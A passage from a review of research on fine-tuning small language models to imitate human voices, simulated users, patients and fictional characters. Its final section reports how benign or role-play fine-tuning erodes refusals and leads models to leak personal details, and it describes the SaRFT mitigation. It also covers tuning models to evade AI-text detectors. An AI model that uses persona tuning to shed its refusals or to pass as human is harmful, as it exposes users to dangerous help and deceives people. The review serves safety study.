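| UserLM 8B | 5.6 | 4.3 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the instruct models do better than the base models in every column, even though base models are the better starting point for it.

The most likely explanation is that the untuned base models have too little context to identify the kind of text they are predicting. An instruct model has trained on a huge number of conversations in chat format, so it gives a user request high probability there even though it wasn't trained to write one. A base model spreads its probability over many other kinds of text. Two results support this. Stating the goal helps the 8B base model a great deal, and on PRISM brings it close to its instruct version (40.9 compared with 36.3). The 8B base model is also much worse than the 1B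 base model on WildChat, which would be strange if the figures mainly measured how well a model has learned the way people write.

Every fine-tuning example is a user's message, so a base model quickly learns to write as a user. An instruct model learns this too, but must also unlearn the habit of answering like an assistant. Naous and colleagues similarly describe base models as neutral starting points that developers can train to play either the user or the assistant. A base model is therefore a better starting point for a simulated user, although it isn't a good simulated user before fine-tuning and has no safety training.

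UserLM learned from many different people, and its opening messages vary about as much as theirs do. But every fine-tuning example was a message to a chatbot, so nobody knows whether UserLM can still write a formal letter or a ghost story. It also has no way to play a particular kind of user, a feature the team leaves for future work.

### Clients and patients

Unrealistic politeness matters more when the simulated person is supposed to be in distress. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built simulated users to test Ash, a mental health chatbot. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a large model, on up to 160,000 real sessions from users who had consented to research. Each simulated user had a profile, a history with the chatbot and a summary of the session to act out.

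Without fine-tuning, the models simulated clients who were implausibly cooperative. GPT-4o's clients were almost never aggressive towards the chatbot. The prompted models' clients also disagreed with the chatbot too rarely, and agreed with it or talked about changing their behaviour too often. Fine-tuning brought the rates of all these behaviours close to those of real users.

The effect on variety was less straightforward. The first measure in the table is the share of a session's word pairs that are distinct. MAUVE compares two whole collections of messages, and a higher score means a closer match. Style matching measures how similarly the user and the chatbot use small words such as pronouns and conjunctions, which people tend to adjust to match each other.

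| Writer | Distinct word pairs | MAUVE | Style matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.872 | – | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.651 | 0.121 | 0.716 |
| SFT on 10,000 sessions | 0.756 | 0.936 | 0.690 |
| SFT on 40,000 sessions | 0.782 | 0.919 | 0.698 |
| SFT on 160,000 sessions | 0.728 | 0.944 | 0.699 |
| The same, after three rounds of DPO | 0.841 | 0.974 | 0.715 |

Fine-tuning made the messages as a whole much more like real ones, but increasing the training data from 40,000 sessions to 160,000 made the wording less varied. Zhu and colleagues think the model learned common phrases at the expense of rare ones and came to use one fixed register instead of adapting to the chatbot. Differences in session length may explain part of the word-pair results, since longer sessions repeat more words. The style-matching scores correct for length, but the differences between them are small.

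The team then used DPO to restore some of the variety. They trained a classifier to estimate, after each message, the probability $p_t$ that the session was real. The reward for message $t$ is the change it makes to the log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% gets a reward of −1.4. For the two least convincing messages in each session, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the classifier's scores determined which counted as better. The team trained a new classifier for each round.

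DPO increased variety here, because a repetitive user is easy to recognise as fake. DPO is often the stage of alignment tuning that narrows a model's output, but its effect depends on what the preferences reward. Members of the research team picked out the real session in 67% of pairs after SFT and 55% after three rounds of DPO; chance would be 50%. They judged only 100 pairs at each stage, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

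Sounding real did not guarantee that the simulator was useful. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the chatbots that made the most mistakes with simulated users also made the most with real ones. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation was 0.63 for the prompted Llama and only 0.53 after SFT on 160,000 sessions. It rose to 0.82 after two rounds of DPO, then fell to 0.78 after the third.

So one fine-tuned model can play many clients if it is trained on descriptions of who is speaking. The study doesn't compare this model's range with a base model's, because its "base" models are prompted instruct models.

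Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025), in *Eeyore*, tried something similar with a small model, to give counsellors a convincing patient with depression to practise on. They trained their model, also called Eeyore, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,042 conversations between people, including Reddit threads, counselling transcripts and crowdsourced support chats. GPT-4o extracted a profile from each conversation, with details such as symptoms, their severity and patterns of thought. Moderate and severe depression dominated the original collection, so the team rebalanced it to stop the model from playing every patient that way.

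The team then ran two rounds of DPO. For the first, they changed 30% of the details in a profile, for example by making a severe symptom mild, and had the model reply under both versions. They labelled the reply to the altered profile as the worse answer in each of 1,933 pairs. This teaches the model to make different patients sound different, which ordinary SFT doesn't directly reward. For the second round, counsellors and senior psychology students chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn, which produced 250 usable pairs.

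Fifteen experts then talked to Eeyore and to two systems that used elaborate prompts to make GPT-4o play a patient. On average, they rated Eeyore higher on all five scales, with the largest gains in avoiding AI-like replies and expressing emotion subtly, although not every difference was statistically significant. Scores from an automatic interviewer hardly differed between the systems. For portraying the severity of symptoms, Eeyore scored 4.29 out of 5 and the others 4.22 and 4.28. Liu and colleagues trust the experts more, which seems right because language models are unreliable judges of role-play.

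Eeyore's win over GPT-4o at sounding depressed is impressive for an 8B model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The team didn't test the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same profiles, or Eeyore before DPO. The first comparison matters because Wu and colleagues drew strong emotion out of a 7B model with no extra training. The team didn't try a base model either. If the UserLM results carry over, a base model might have made a more natural patient, though perhaps it would have followed its profile slightly less well.

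Eeyore is trained to play a range of patients, but each expert rated the systems on a single profile, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a mildly depressed student and a severely depressed retiree would sound like different people. The model also needed decoding rules to stop it from ending its replies too soon, another sign that a small model with a realistic voice can have technical faults.

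### One voice at a time

Many developers don't want a range. They want a model that always sounds a certain way, and this is easier to achieve. Marquardt and Brule wanted a 1B instruct model to sound natural when a voice assistant reads its answers aloud. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then rewrite each answer until it was conversational enough. Their measure was the Flesch reading-ease score:

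$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 76, while one with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 43. Training answers had to score at least 75, and the team counted a model's answer as conversational if it scored at least 60.

With a detailed prompt that even named the target score, the original model passed 23.1% of the time. After LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, it passed 97.4% of the time with a much shorter prompt. One hundred examples can be enough, but this depends on the settings. Marquardt and Brule tried 18 combinations of settings on the 1B model, and with 100 examples only three had pass rates above 90%. All three combined the highest learning rate with compressed weights. The other 15 ranged from 23% to 78%. With 1,000 examples,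 11 combinations exceeded 90%, and with 9,000, 12 did. Someone who tried only one combination could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

The measure is also crude, since a children's encyclopedia would pass it. But an example answer suggests that the tone did change. The fine-tuned model's answer about a software process included the phrase "Think of it like this" and explained the steps in plain words. The original model's answer described the process as "a game-changer" and started a numbered list. Still, fine-tuning replaced one narrow voice with another, and the new one is Gemini's version of casual speech rather than a person's. The study didn't test other tones or a base model, and its sponsor sells software for deploying such models.

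Game characters also need a single voice. In *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, Andreasen and Esterle (2026) used LoRA to train a merchant's personality into DistilGPT-2, TinyLlama 1.1B and Mistral 7B. Because the persona is in the weights, the prompt has room for what the merchant knows and remembers about the player. One trained model can serve every merchant in a game, each with separate memories but the same voice.

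The training data started with 10 to 20 handwritten exchanges. The researchers used models fine-tuned on small sets to generate larger ones, ending with a set of about 115 exchanges and another of about 564. More data mostly made the characters worse. The share of answers that were factually right, or were proper refusals of questions outside the merchant's knowledge, fell from 55% with the small set to 39% with the large one for TinyLlama, and from 16% to 9% for DistilGPT-2. Mistral 7B reached 93% with the small set. Andreasen and Esterle suspect that poorer data or overfitting caused the decline. A model trained on the smaller set generated the larger one, so any mistakes could have multiplied.

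None of their tests measures whether the merchant sounds like a merchant. The closest is a count of grammar and style errors, on which Mistral 7B scored zero, but that count would penalize a character who speaks in a strong regional dialect. The study shows that a fixed character can run on a home computer. It doesn't show that fine-tuning gave the character a voice, because they didn't test any model before fine-tuning.

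The best evidence that fine-tuning can capture a distinctive human voice comes from a much larger model. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author being imitated. In blind comparisons, the writers preferred one another's passages to the models' 82.7% of the time.

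The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, then trained it to turn the description back into the original passage. They left the test passage out of the training data. This time, the expert judges preferred the model's version in 62% of comparisons.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a companion paper to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, measures stylistic imitation and writing quality separately. After fine-tuning, trained readers' odds of choosing the model's passage were 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style but only 1.87 for writing quality. The paper attributes the reversal in readers' preferences to fine-tuning removing recognisable AI habits, such as clichés.

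Twenty excerpts in a prompt evidently didn't bring out voices that fine-tuning could produce. But fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens of the author's work on average, so the model may have learned the voice from the books instead of recovering something that alignment tuning had hidden. Fine-tuning GPT-4o's base model on the same books would help settle this, but OpenAI doesn't offer that model. The first round also involved more authors and two other models, so the two percentages aren't perfectly comparable.

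The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each of the thirty authors. Together, the models cover a wide range of styles, but each one may still be narrow. The researchers didn't test whether the model trained on Ottessa Moshfegh could write like Kazuo Ishiguro or anyone else.

### Replies that change with the user

*PersonaFactory* tests range more directly by measuring whether a fine-tuned assistant changes its style for different people. The researchers rewrote the users' messages in existing conversations to match the different typing habits of invented people. Other models then wrote new replies in three ways: with no information about the user, with a description of the user, or with that description and one of 12 response styles. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on 100,000 conversations of each kind.

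The test used 300 requests, each written in 12 users' voices. The first two columns below are correlations between the user's message and the reply. The last is the average distance in style between the 12 replies to the same request.

| Model | Formality | Emoji | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.254 |
| Llama, no information about the user | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.187 |
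| Llama, user described | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.293 |
| Llama, user described and response style | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.313 |
| Apertus, no information about the user | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.185 |
| Apertus, user described | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.380 |
| Apertus, user described and response style | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.275 |

The models trained on replies written without information about the user followed the user's formality most consistently but varied least overall. Correlation measures how consistently replies become more formal as messages do, not by how much, so it can be high even when a model's formality barely changes. Selecting by correlation alone would have picked the model with the narrowest range in each family.

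Training on replies written for a particular user gave both Llama and Apertus a wider range than training on ordinary replies. Llama's range was wider than the official instruct version's when trained on the user-specific replies, but narrower when trained on ordinary ones. Adding response styles made Llama slightly more varied and Apertus less varied. Each condition was run only once, so such differences could be due to chance.

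The main finding held up in a second experiment with three training runs. The researchers fine-tuned a newer Apertus 8B base model on about 80,000 conversations, either in their original form or with the users' messages restyled and new replies written to match. Variety of style was 0.325 with the new conversations and 0.227 with the originals. The correlation for emoji was also higher with the new conversations, at 0.39 compared with 0.13, and the content of the replies was about equally stable across users in both cases.

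Both versions started from the same base model, so this was a form of alignment tuning by demonstration. How uniform the resulting assistant was depended on the replies in the examples. The researchers didn't measure the untuned base model, so we don't know how much of its original range either version kept. Language models also wrote the new replies, so the wider range is still a range of assistant styles. The rewritten user messages were also exaggerated, with greetings, slang and emoji several times as common as in real people's messages.

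## Why does fine-tuning fail in other studies?

Other researchers have fine-tuned models of about the same size and found little or no improvement. The most detailed of these studies is *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, in which Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies in the style of real social media users. Eight of the models had 4B to 8B parameters, and the ninth was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

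### Imitating people on social media

The team took 250 users from X and 492 from a politics forum on Reddit. It also used 59 Bluesky "users", each a cluster of similar accounts, because the source dataset, *BluePrint* (2025), groups people that way. For each user, each model wrote one-sentence replies to 20 messages. The team then trained a classifier to tell model replies from human ones.

The first prompt simply asked for a reply. The team then added one aid at a time:

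1. a description of the user, written by GPT-4o from the user's earlier replies
2. ten of those replies as examples
3. related posts by the same user, retrieved by similarity
4. fine-tuning on the full training set with a parameter-efficient method, the family that includes LoRA

The description made almost no difference. The examples lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2% to 6%, and the retrieved posts lowered it by a further 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier.

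In the same study, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Apertus were harder to detect than the instruct versions when given only the description. This was almost always still true in their best set-ups, where the classifier was right 75% to 85% of the time. The 70B model did no better than the small ones.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does little for realism and can harm it, but their results differ by type of model. Fine-tuning mainly helped the instruct models, and the best set-up for several of them included it. Most of the models that became much easier to detect after fine-tuning were base models.

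This is roughly what should happen if fine-tuning restores something, since only the instruct models have assistant habits to lose. The gap between instruct and base models also shrank considerably in the best set-ups. However, the instruct models were easier to detect at the start, so they had more room to improve. Training any set of models on the same posts would also tend to make them more alike, whether or not it restored anything.

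The base models imitated people better from examples alone than after fine-tuning, which suggests that the style they learned in fine-tuning wasn't quite human. This may be because the training set appears to have pooled all the users, which would teach a model their average voice, but the team didn't test this. They also never tried fine-tuning without the examples and retrieved posts, so the study only shows what training adds to a prompt that already contains a lot of the user's writing.

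### Emotion and meaning

To find out what made the models' text detectable, the team trained a second classifier on interpretable features such as word length, emoji and toxicity. With only the user description in the prompt, toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. In the best set-ups, hashtags and emoji mattered much less, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity moved up the ranking on X and Reddit, but this could be because other features became less useful rather than because the gap in toxicity grew.

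A separate analysis counted words in 194 categories of topic and emotion. On X, the number of categories that often differed from human writing fell from 15–20 to seven, and only three models still differed at all. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion on Reddit. Two of the three models that still differed on X, Apertus and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, were among the hardest to detect, so text that evades a classifier can evidently still differ from human writing in emotion.

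The more human-sounding replies were also less similar in meaning to what the real users wrote. The median similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from about 0.34 to just under 0.3 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.2 on Reddit. On X it was already below 0.2 and fell slightly.

The team then had the models write 20 candidates for each reply and tried two ways of choosing among them. Choosing the candidate a classifier rated most human-like usually cut detection by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but similarity stayed low. Choosing the candidate closest to the real reply raised median similarity to about 0.5 on Bluesky, 0.3 on X and 0.4 on Reddit, but did not reliably make detection harder. The two methods picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

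Pagan and colleagues see this as a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and saying what people would say. The trade-off may partly exist because people are unpredictable. A bland reply that repeats the topic of a post is probably always somewhat similar to the real reply, while a joke or an insult usually differs from what the person actually wrote.

### Personalities that judges couldn't recognise

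Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, tried to train personalities into the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They used the Myers-Briggs system, which is convenient because it consists of four either/or traits, though psychologists criticise it as unreliable. They trained with LoRA on about 582,000 texts, mostly forum posts by people who had stated their type. The rest were everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled.

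Each model then generated 225 dialogues between characters with assigned types. For example, two neighbours argued about face masks in a supermarket. Three language models of 24B to 32B parameters classified the characters' types from the dialogues. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their consensus before and after fine-tuning with the smaller of two LoRA set-ups.

| Trait | Ministral, before | Ministral, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
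|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert or extravert | 60 | 46 | 53 | 46 |
| Sensing or intuition | 62 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| Thinking or feeling | 82 | 74 | 79 | 78 |
| Judging or perceiving | 76 | 63 | 73 | 67 |

Fine-tuning made every trait harder to recognise, and the larger LoRA set-up gave similar results. Only the one-point drop for Qwen wasn't statistically significant.

The judges often disagreed, especially about sensing and intuition, where their agreement was sometimes close to chance. Krabbe and Shi therefore advise caution. But unreliable judges would make the scores noisier both before and after training, so their unreliability doesn't easily explain why nearly every score fell.

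The training data is a more likely cause. Most of it was forum posts, while the test was spoken conversation, and the generated dialogue sometimes sounded like a forum post. One speaker signed off with "Love you lots!", which Krabbe and Shi note would be odd at work. Many posts probably read the same whatever the writer's type, so training on them would teach a model to rely less on the type in its prompt. Krabbe and Shi also applied LoRA only to the attention layers. In Thinking Machines' tests, this did worse than applying it more widely. Krabbe and Shi didn't try other layers or other data, so none of these explanations has been tested.

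### A narrower population

A model can also play one character well and still make a whole population too uniform. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with CoSER-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on literary characters. They measured how many of the five possible answers the personas effectively used on each question:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_{c=1}^{5} p_c^2}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of personas that chose answer $c$. $E$ is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 5 if all five answers are equally common.

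| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CoSER-Llama-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality test: share of human spheres covered | 47% | 16% | 100% |
| Personality test: effective number of answers | 3.36 | 1.36 | 3.69 |
| Personality test: correlation with assigned traits | 0.92 | 0.80 | – |
| Moral dilemmas: effective number of answers | 2.99 | 4.27 | – |
| Self-introductions: dimensions of variation in content | 16.6 | 21.4 | – |

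On the personality test, the fine-tuned model chose the middle answer 84% of the time. Training on fiction may have made it worse at filling in questionnaires, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its answers to the moral dilemmas became more varied on the same kind of five-point scale.

The self-introductions are closest to a test of voice, because the personas wrote them in their own words. Their content became more varied, but this didn't make the personas more distinct. Differences between personas accounted for 28% of the variation in language, down from 33%.

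Fine-tuning similarly reduced a 32B model's coverage on the personality test, from 64% to 56%. Coverage was 38% in a related model that also went through reinforcement learning. This extra training didn't undo persona collapse, but the comparison didn't include base models, so it can't show whether alignment tuning caused the collapse.

### Learning the format but not the world

Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes small models that play characters from the world of a novel. The developers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3 8B. With LoRA, the model easily learned how to mark actions, address the player and follow a character's profile, but it learned very little about the fictional world. It learned more with a higher learning rate, but it obviously overfit.

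Full fine-tuning raised the 8B model's score on questions about the world from 1.9% to 38.1%. The report gives no scores for LoRA, so the size of the difference between the two methods is unknown. LoRA's weakness at learning facts matters less if the prompt supplies them, as it did for the game merchant with separate memories. LoRA did learn the surface features of the dialogue, so this weakness isn't evidence that it can't learn a voice.

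A trained voice can also weaken when the task changes. In May 2026, researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B that an earlier project had trained to play characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful ones. A classifier identified ten of these characters from the models' chat replies with a score of 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1. When the same models did tasks that involved calling software tools and ended in sending an email, the score on the emails' text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

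The characters hadn't disappeared, since the score was still above chance, which was about 0.09 and close to what the models scored before character training. But the classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may have missed characters that came across differently in an email. People also tend to drop their sarcasm in work emails, especially when writing on someone else's behalf. Both the kind of text and the kind of task changed, so the results don't show which one weakened the characters. Testing an email written in an ordinary chat would help separate the two.

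### How the failures differ from the successes

UserLM is the clearest success among the small models. The table compares it with the social media study and the personality study on six conditions that might explain the different results.

| Condition | UserLM | Social media replies | Personality types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base | Four base, five tuned | Instruct |
| Training text | People's messages to chatbots | People's posts | People's posts, some dialogues |
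| Voices | Many users | Many users | 16 types |
| Training method | Full | Parameter-efficient | LoRA |
| Prompt it had to beat | Detailed instructions | Description, examples and retrieved posts | Assigned type and scenario |
| Measure | General AI detector, tests of user behaviour | Classifier trained on the models' replies | Language models as judges |

The studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which condition matters. Experiments that change one condition at a time provide better evidence.

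The strength of the prompt is the best-tested condition. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, fine-tuned three 8B instruct models on replies by 3,800 users per language and tested them on 650 other users. They varied how much the prompt revealed about the user. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B in English and show the distance in meaning from the real reply, so lower is better.

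| Information in the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the post to answer | 0.615 | 0.418 | 0.197 |
| Description of the user | 0.513 | 0.407 | 0.106 |
| Up to 29 earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 | 0.029 |
| Description and earlier replies | 0.420 | 0.397 | 0.023 |

Fine-tuning helped more than eight times as much with the weakest prompt as with the strongest. Without examples, the original model's replies were over four times too long, so much of the benefit probably came from learning that people write short replies, which the model can also learn from a few examples in the prompt.

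This makes the small effect in the social media study less surprising, because Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned only after adding examples and retrieved posts. Fine-tuning did better when Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) used a prompt with just three earlier replies. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, they trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 replies, then had a classifier sort English texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned. The classifier scored 0.80 out of 1 at identifying the prompted model's replies but only 0.64 for the fine-tuned model's, so fine-tuning made replies harder to recognise, though still far from impossible.

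The starting model's ability seems to matter in the same way. When Kuaishou GameMind Lab repeated its training on the newer Qwen3.5 9B, it found no stable improvement, because the model already played characters consistently. The developers suspect that their training dialogues, written by an older model, had become outdated. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that LoRA training on Bluesky data improved most models' predictions of human behaviour, but not those of a model that was already good at this. A strong baseline can't explain the personality study, however, because its prompt was fairly simple and fine-tuning still made the results worse.

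Studies conflict on whether fine-tuning works better from a base model or an instruct model. Naous and colleagues got more natural simulated users from base models. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which models imitated two people in role-play conversations and language models judged the results. A score near 0.5 means the judge couldn't tell the imitation from the real person.

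| Starting model and training | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B instruct, no training | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5 4B base, LoRA | 0.431 | 0.475 |
| Qwen3.5 4B instruct, LoRA | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.5 4B instruct, full training | 0.588 | 0.546 |

With LoRA, the base and instruct versions of the 4B model did about equally well, and in a 35B model the instruct version did better than the base version. The training data had fewer than 1,000 examples per person, while UserLM had over a million training samples. A base model may need a lot of text before its advantage shows, but that is a guess. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that simulators should start from base models because these have kept more variety. Even so, the starting checkpoint can't explain the results of the social media study, where fine-tuning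 often made base models worse.

Full training also did better than LoRA in the same small test and in Kuaishou GameMind Lab's experience. LoRA is therefore a plausible reason for some of the failures, but nobody has repeated the social media or personality study with full training. The training objective may matter too. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), an 8B model rewarded for passing as the real user did better on both chat and Reddit than one trained with SFT.

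None of these studies trained the same model on comparable sets of human-written and model-written text, so the effect of the text's source remains largely untested. Human text isn't enough by itself, since the social media and personality studies both used it and fine-tuning still failed. Synthetic text isn't always a handicap either. Full fine-tuning on KuaiRP character lines written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised a 4B model's consistency with its character's profile from 77 to 87 out of 100.

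How closely the training text matches the final task may matter more than who wrote the text, but this too is conjecture. The model also has to know the language well. When Schwager and colleagues trained their models on real comments in Luxembourgish, the replies came closer to the right length but moved further in meaning from the real replies.

One set of added weights can serve many people if the prompt shows whose voice to use. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a single LoRA trained on many scientific authors matched style best among the standard methods when it received three abstracts by the target author. But shared training may mostly teach what the writers have in common. In Schwager and colleagues' experiment, giving the fine-tuned model information about the user reduced the distance only from 0.418 to 0.397. None of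 these studies compares shared and separate training on the same people, so it is still a hypothesis that pooling users produced an average voice in the social media study.

Fine-tuning can succeed on one measure and fail on another. UserLM did well against a general detector, which mainly recognises assistant prose, while the social media models were tested with a classifier trained on their own replies, which could learn any oddity they had. Naous and colleagues didn't run that harder test on UserLM. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with real people on 165 tasks that they worked through with an AI agent. Four of the simulators were models fine-tuned to behave like people, including UserLM 8B and an 8B version of CoSER, and none of the four matched real users.

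## What does a small model lose when it is fine-tuned for a voice?

Developers who fine-tune a model for a voice want it to lose some habits from alignment tuning. A game villain shouldn't begin with "I'd be happy to help", and a simulated customer shouldn't stay polite through repeated bad service. But alignment tuning also taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, correct users' mistakes and protect private details. Fine-tuning can weaken these behaviors too, even when the new training text doesn't discourage them.

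Whether a behavior counts as a loss can depend on how the model is used. A simulated patient that agrees with a false belief about medicine may be playing its role well, but a health chatbot that does the same could hurt someone. The risk also depends on the starting model. UserLM needs guardrails because it came from a base model that was never trained to refuse, whereas a model fine-tuned from an instruct model can lose refusals that its developer assumes it still has. Other losses are unrelated to safety. In the social media study, the more human-sounding replies were less similar in meaning to what the real users wrote.

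### Refusing dangerous requests

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first evidence, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that harmless data can weaken refusals. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, for one pass each. They gave it 330 requests that broke the developers' usage policies, and GPT-4 rated how harmful each reply was. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model of undisclosed size, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly.

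Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its safety training, or learning to always give a helpful answer may conflict with refusing. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding examples of refusals helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 20% to 22%, still about four times its original level.

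Unlike Alpaca and Dolly, role-play data trains a model to use a particular voice. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each to play a different character or public figure. The original model refused 98.5% of harmful requests, while the 95 versions refused 74.8% on average.

The risk varied greatly with the character. The version playing Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking version refused 88.9%, and one called Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

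A user can act on dangerous instructions even when they are written in Krueger's voice, and a model can refuse in character, as the sarcastic one in Lambert's example did. The Krueger model's lower refusal rate is therefore still a loss, even if helping with a crime is true to the character. At least some of the loss is accidental, because the Hawking version also refused less often than the original model, although nothing about Hawking calls for helping with crimes.

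Zhao and colleagues' remedy, called SaRFT, first identifies the training examples that are most likely to do damage. It uses the original model to calculate the probability of each training reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ under two system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to be unsafe. An example counts as risky if the second prompt makes the reply more likely:

$$\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x) > \pi_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)$$

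Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a KL penalty for drifting from the original model on the risky examples. SaRFT marked about 40% of Krueger's examples as risky, compared with 20% of Hawking's.

The table shows average results for ten characters with full fine-tuning. The refusal figures are percentages, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The role-play score measures how much the model's wording overlaps with reference answers.

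| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, SFT | Refusals, SaRFT | Role-play, original | Role-play, SFT | Role-play, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 21.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 19.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

SaRFT prevented 56% to 82% of the loss of refusals and barely changed the role-play score. That score is based on overlap in wording, a crude measure of voice, so a subtler loss of character could go unnoticed.

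Most of the safety improvement came from the penalty itself rather than the choice of examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of requests, achieving about 70% of the improvement. But its role-play score was 25.6, lower than with ordinary SFT. Choosing the risky examples made the model safer and kept the penalty from interfering with the character.

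### When role-play data does no harm

Role-play data doesn't weaken every model's refusals. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the instruct models Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with LoRA on harmless data. They use "role-play" to mean instructing a model to act as someone in a certain job, such as a medical professional, so their results concern a model's identity more than its style.

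One of their datasets is GPT-4's answers to questions about Singapore. Thousands of the answers contain a phrase such as "as an AI". The researchers rewrote the answers more concisely, then made one version without those phrases and another with an added instruction to act as a tour guide. The table shows the percentage of plainly harmful questions that each model answered unsafely.

| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
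|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Answers with "as an AI" phrases | 3.1 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| The same, as a tour guide | 4.5 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Answers without the phrases | 39.3 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| The same, as a tour guide | 64.2 | 32.8 | 6.4 |

Li and colleagues made five comparisons between training with and without a role across all their datasets. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers more often with the role in all five. Mistral and Qwen2 each did so more often in three and less often in two. Li and colleagues suspect the difference between models comes from the system prompts or refusal examples in each model's original tuning.

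Removing the "as an AI" phrases mattered more than adding a role. This is a problem for anyone training a persona, because a persona should lose those phrases. In Llama 3, removing them also weakened refusals, so the two seem to be linked. In Qwen2 they were almost independent, so a developer can't assume that either result will carry over to another model.

### Private information

Real conversations are attractive training data for a natural voice, but they contain personal details. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained chat models of up to 8B parameters on 5,000 pairs of messages from a booking company's customer support, both with and without the personal data.

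On a set of harmful requests, the average rate of clear refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%. The models complied much more often, especially when the training messages included personal data. With that data, more than 10% of replies were harmful and leaked personal details. The models also gave out irrelevant personal details when answering philosophical questions, and often steered the conversation back to bookings.

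Choudhari and Singh also tried swapping the customer's and agent's roles in the training data, which reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals. Removing personal data before training wouldn't solve the whole problem, because refusals fell without that data too.

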